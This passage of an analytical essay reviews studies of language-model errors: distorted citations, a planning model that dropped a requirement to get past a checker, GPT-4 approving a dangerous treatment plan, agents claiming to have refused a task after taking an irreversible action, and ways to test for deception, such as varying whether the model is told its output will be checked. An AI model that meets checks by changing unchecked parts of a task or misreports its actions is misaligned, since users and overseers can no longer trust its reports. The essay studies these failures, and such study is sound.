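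Niimi presents this as a trade-off between following the rule and telling the truth, but the last row of the table suggests that the trade-off is only partial, because most of the violations that disappeared were not replaced by falsehoods. Reasoning apparently also helped the models come up with real journal articles. On a separate accuracy score that ignored the journal rule, the number of fully accurate records rose from 140 to 166 with GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 with Gemini.

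Under most definitions, both the altered and the invented records are hallucinations, although the paper's title contrasts distortion with hallucination. An invented article also fits the gap-filling sense of confabulation, but Autoformer's false venue fits it only if the model hadn't memorised the true one. Niimi argues that the model should have memorised the details of such a widely cited paper, but did not test this by asking the same model where Autoformer appeared.

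### A requirement that disappeared during repair

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in plans for machines. In the system it describes, a language model turns a request into a plan and a set of formal rules. One program looks for contradictions between the plan and the rules, and another searches for movements that satisfy both. If the search fails, the model receives a report of what went wrong and revises the plan.

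In the paper's main example, two trucks must drive to their destinations at the same time, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least one metre apart. Their direct routes cross, and both trucks would reach the crossing at the same moment. The paper shows how the model can repair this plan properly. The model first sends one truck on a 37-metre detour, which takes too long at one metre per second. It then finds two 20-metre routes that let the trucks drive at the same time and stay about seven metres apart.

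After some collision reports, however, the model made one truck wait until the other had finished. This plan was safe and executable, so the search succeeded and the model received no further report, even though the plan no longer met the requirement that the trucks move in parallel. Dai and colleagues say the model omitted the requirement unintentionally, and they count such plans as failures.

The 20-second deadline should have ruled this plan out, since two direct trips in a row take about 28 seconds. The change could pass unnoticed only if the mission had a looser deadline or none, or if the model had left the deadline out of the formal rules. Like U-Define's model checker, the programs test only what the language model has written, and here the model could rewrite the part of the plan that made the trucks move together.

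Such losses were uncommon with GPT-5. It produced an executable result in 91.4% of 140 runs, and in 87.9% the result also satisfied the original request. None of the five runs that account for the difference came from the truck scene, so the dropped requirement presumably occurred with another model or another version of the system.

"Omitted requirement" is a better label for this error than confabulation, because the request had no gap to fill. But the error resembles Niimi's distorted records, because the model satisfied the tested rule by changing something that no check covered.

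### Whether the meningitis plan was a confabulation

*Black Box Warning* uses "confabulation" for the errors in GPT-3.5's 2023 treatment plan for cryptococcal meningitis. The paper defines confabulations as "coherent and confident but incorrect statements", and the plan's advice to start HIV drugs early fits that definition.

The gap-filling sense fits less well, at least for the advice on pressure in the skull, because the plan included the right treatment but gave it the wrong priority. It mentioned draining fluid only as something to consider "if necessary" alongside medication.

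The specialists then asked GPT-4 to assess the plan, and it described it as comprehensive and in line with clinical guidelines. They also asked when HIV treatment should start, and GPT-4 repeated the dangerous advice, citing World Health Organization guidelines that strongly recommend against it. This citation is closer to distortion than to invention, because the organisation's guidelines on the disease exist but don't support the claim.

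When the specialists described the trial that had found higher mortality, GPT-4 accepted the point and gave a full reference with the correct year, 2014, though the same reply repeated the specialists' mistaken date of 2010. GPT-4 evidently had some record of the trial. But the specialists had just stated the finding in their question, so the reply doesn't prove that GPT-4 could have recalled it unprompted. Kim and colleagues' rewording test doesn't allow such hints, so the exchange can't settle the matter under that test.

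The possible causes the specialists list include missing context, conflicting training data and misreading an ambiguous prompt. "Dangerous factual error" is accurate whichever was responsible. "Confabulation" is also correct in the specialists' broad sense, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model lacked the information.

### False verdicts on a plan

GPT-4's approval of the treatment plan was itself a false report. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured how often GPT-4 misjudged solutions to formal problems, for which a program could establish the right verdict:

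| Problem | Valid solutions rejected | Invalid solutions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Stacking blocks | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Stacking blocks, with disguised names | 97.1% | 0.5% |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 20.7% | 10.4% |

GPT-4 judged graph colourings correctly 72.4% of the time, but it would have scored 76.4% by rejecting every colouring. Its criticisms often mentioned edges that didn't exist, like the invented edges in Heyman and Zylberberg's study, and in the block problems it was often wrong about whether preconditions held. Some of its verdicts contradicted its own arithmetic. Given expressions that all equalled 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but approved only 79.1%.

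These mistakes affected the results when GPT-4 revised its answers until it judged one correct. Its share of correct graph colourings fell from 16% to 2%, though its share of correct block-stacking plans rose from 40% to 55%. When an exact program judged the answers instead, the shares rose to as high as 38% and 87%.

Later models plan much better than GPT-4. As its title indicates, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that the best language models are comparable to specialised planning programs. The study still used an external validator to check every plan, because nothing in a language model guarantees that a plan is valid.

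Recent studies also support external checking. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used a second call to the same model to review each action before an agent took it. Illegal actions ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks with this critic and 67% without it, and many more attempts ran out of steps with the critic. Their models were old too, but Dai and colleagues had similar reasons to use an external program with GPT-5. Their system succeeded in 87.9% of runs when the program's feedback to GPT-5 identified exactly what had failed, and in 63.6% when the feedback showed only that something had failed.

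A plan can also obey every rule and still miss its goal. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite a simple prompt, 45% of its plans for solvable tasks could be carried out from start to finish, but only 25% reached the goal. Anyone who checked only whether the actions were possible would have wrongly counted the other 20% as successes.

Agents also sometimes misreport what they have done. In *AgentAbstain*, some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused the task. A log of the agent's actions reveals the false claim, but a user who read only the final message would be reassured. In another case, an agent had to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. It cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat and told the user that the rebooking had failed. The report was true, but the agent should have found a seat before cancelling.

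### Explanations that don't match how the model got its answer

An unfaithful explanation can accompany a correct plan, so it needs its own label. A clinical parallel is Henry, the patient who explained having four children by saying they were adopted. NIST's term "confabulated logic" covers some unfaithful explanations.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can*, call the problem "hallucinated reasoning" and propose a way to measure it. They give each explanation a plausibility score *P* and a faithfulness score *F*, and apply the rule

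$$E \text{ is hallucinated} \iff P \ge 4 \text{ and } F \le 2$$

The idea is sound, because an explanation that is both convincing and wrong about the model's reasoning is particularly likely to mislead. The difficulty is in how they calculate *F*. An explanation starts with one point and gains another for each of four features:

- It reuses enough of the question's keywords.
- It contains the model's answer.
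- Its consecutive steps share words.
- It includes a word such as "because" or "therefore".

None of these features depends on how the model produced the answer. If the bakery's chatbot wrote "Ben does job B at 11:00 because Ben starts work at 11:00", the explanation would probably score well for faithfulness, even though the reason is false and the chatbot may not have used it to make the schedule.

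The rule counted only 0.5% of the 999 explanations, or about five, as hallucinated. The explanations came from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, so the rate is weak evidence about current chatbots. The rule is also unlikely to flag many explanations from any model. Both scores rise when an explanation reuses the question's words and when its neighbouring sentences overlap, so an explanation with a high *P* will seldom have a low *F*.

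A more direct test is to change the fact that the model cites as its reason. Suppose the chatbot gives Ben a job and explains that Ana leaves at noon. A tester can extend Ana's shift to 15:00 and run the request several times. If Ben still gets the job every time and the chatbot gives a different reason, the original reason probably had little influence on the choice.

### What would count as evidence of deception

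A misleading falsehood in a model's output is deliberate deception only if the model had the correct information and produced the falsehood because of what it would lead someone to believe. Niimi warns of a tendency toward "deceptive behaviors" in reasoning models, but did not examine the models' reasoning. The altered records alone can't establish deception, because a model might produce them through poor recall or pressure to complete the list.

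Two more experiments could separate these explanations. One could ask the model in a new conversation where Autoformer appeared. If it can't answer correctly, the false venue filled a gap in its knowledge. If it can, one could then repeat the original request but allow fewer than ten articles. If the false venues disappear, the demand for a full list probably caused them.

Evidence of deception would be stronger if the model's behaviour depended on whether anyone was likely to notice. Researchers could tell it in some runs that a librarian will look up every venue, and in others that nobody will. If the model can recall the correct venues but alters more of them when it is told nobody will check, poor memory alone would be an unlikely explanation, although the warning might also make the model more careful. Reasoning text that described disguising a conference paper to satisfy the user would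 be further evidence, but its absence would prove little, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model produced its answer.

Calling an error innocent also requires evidence. Dai and colleagues are probably right that the model dropped the parallel requirement unintentionally, but the finished plan would look the same if the model had knowingly dropped it to avoid a collision. Even a knowing change would not be deceptive if the model told the user about it.
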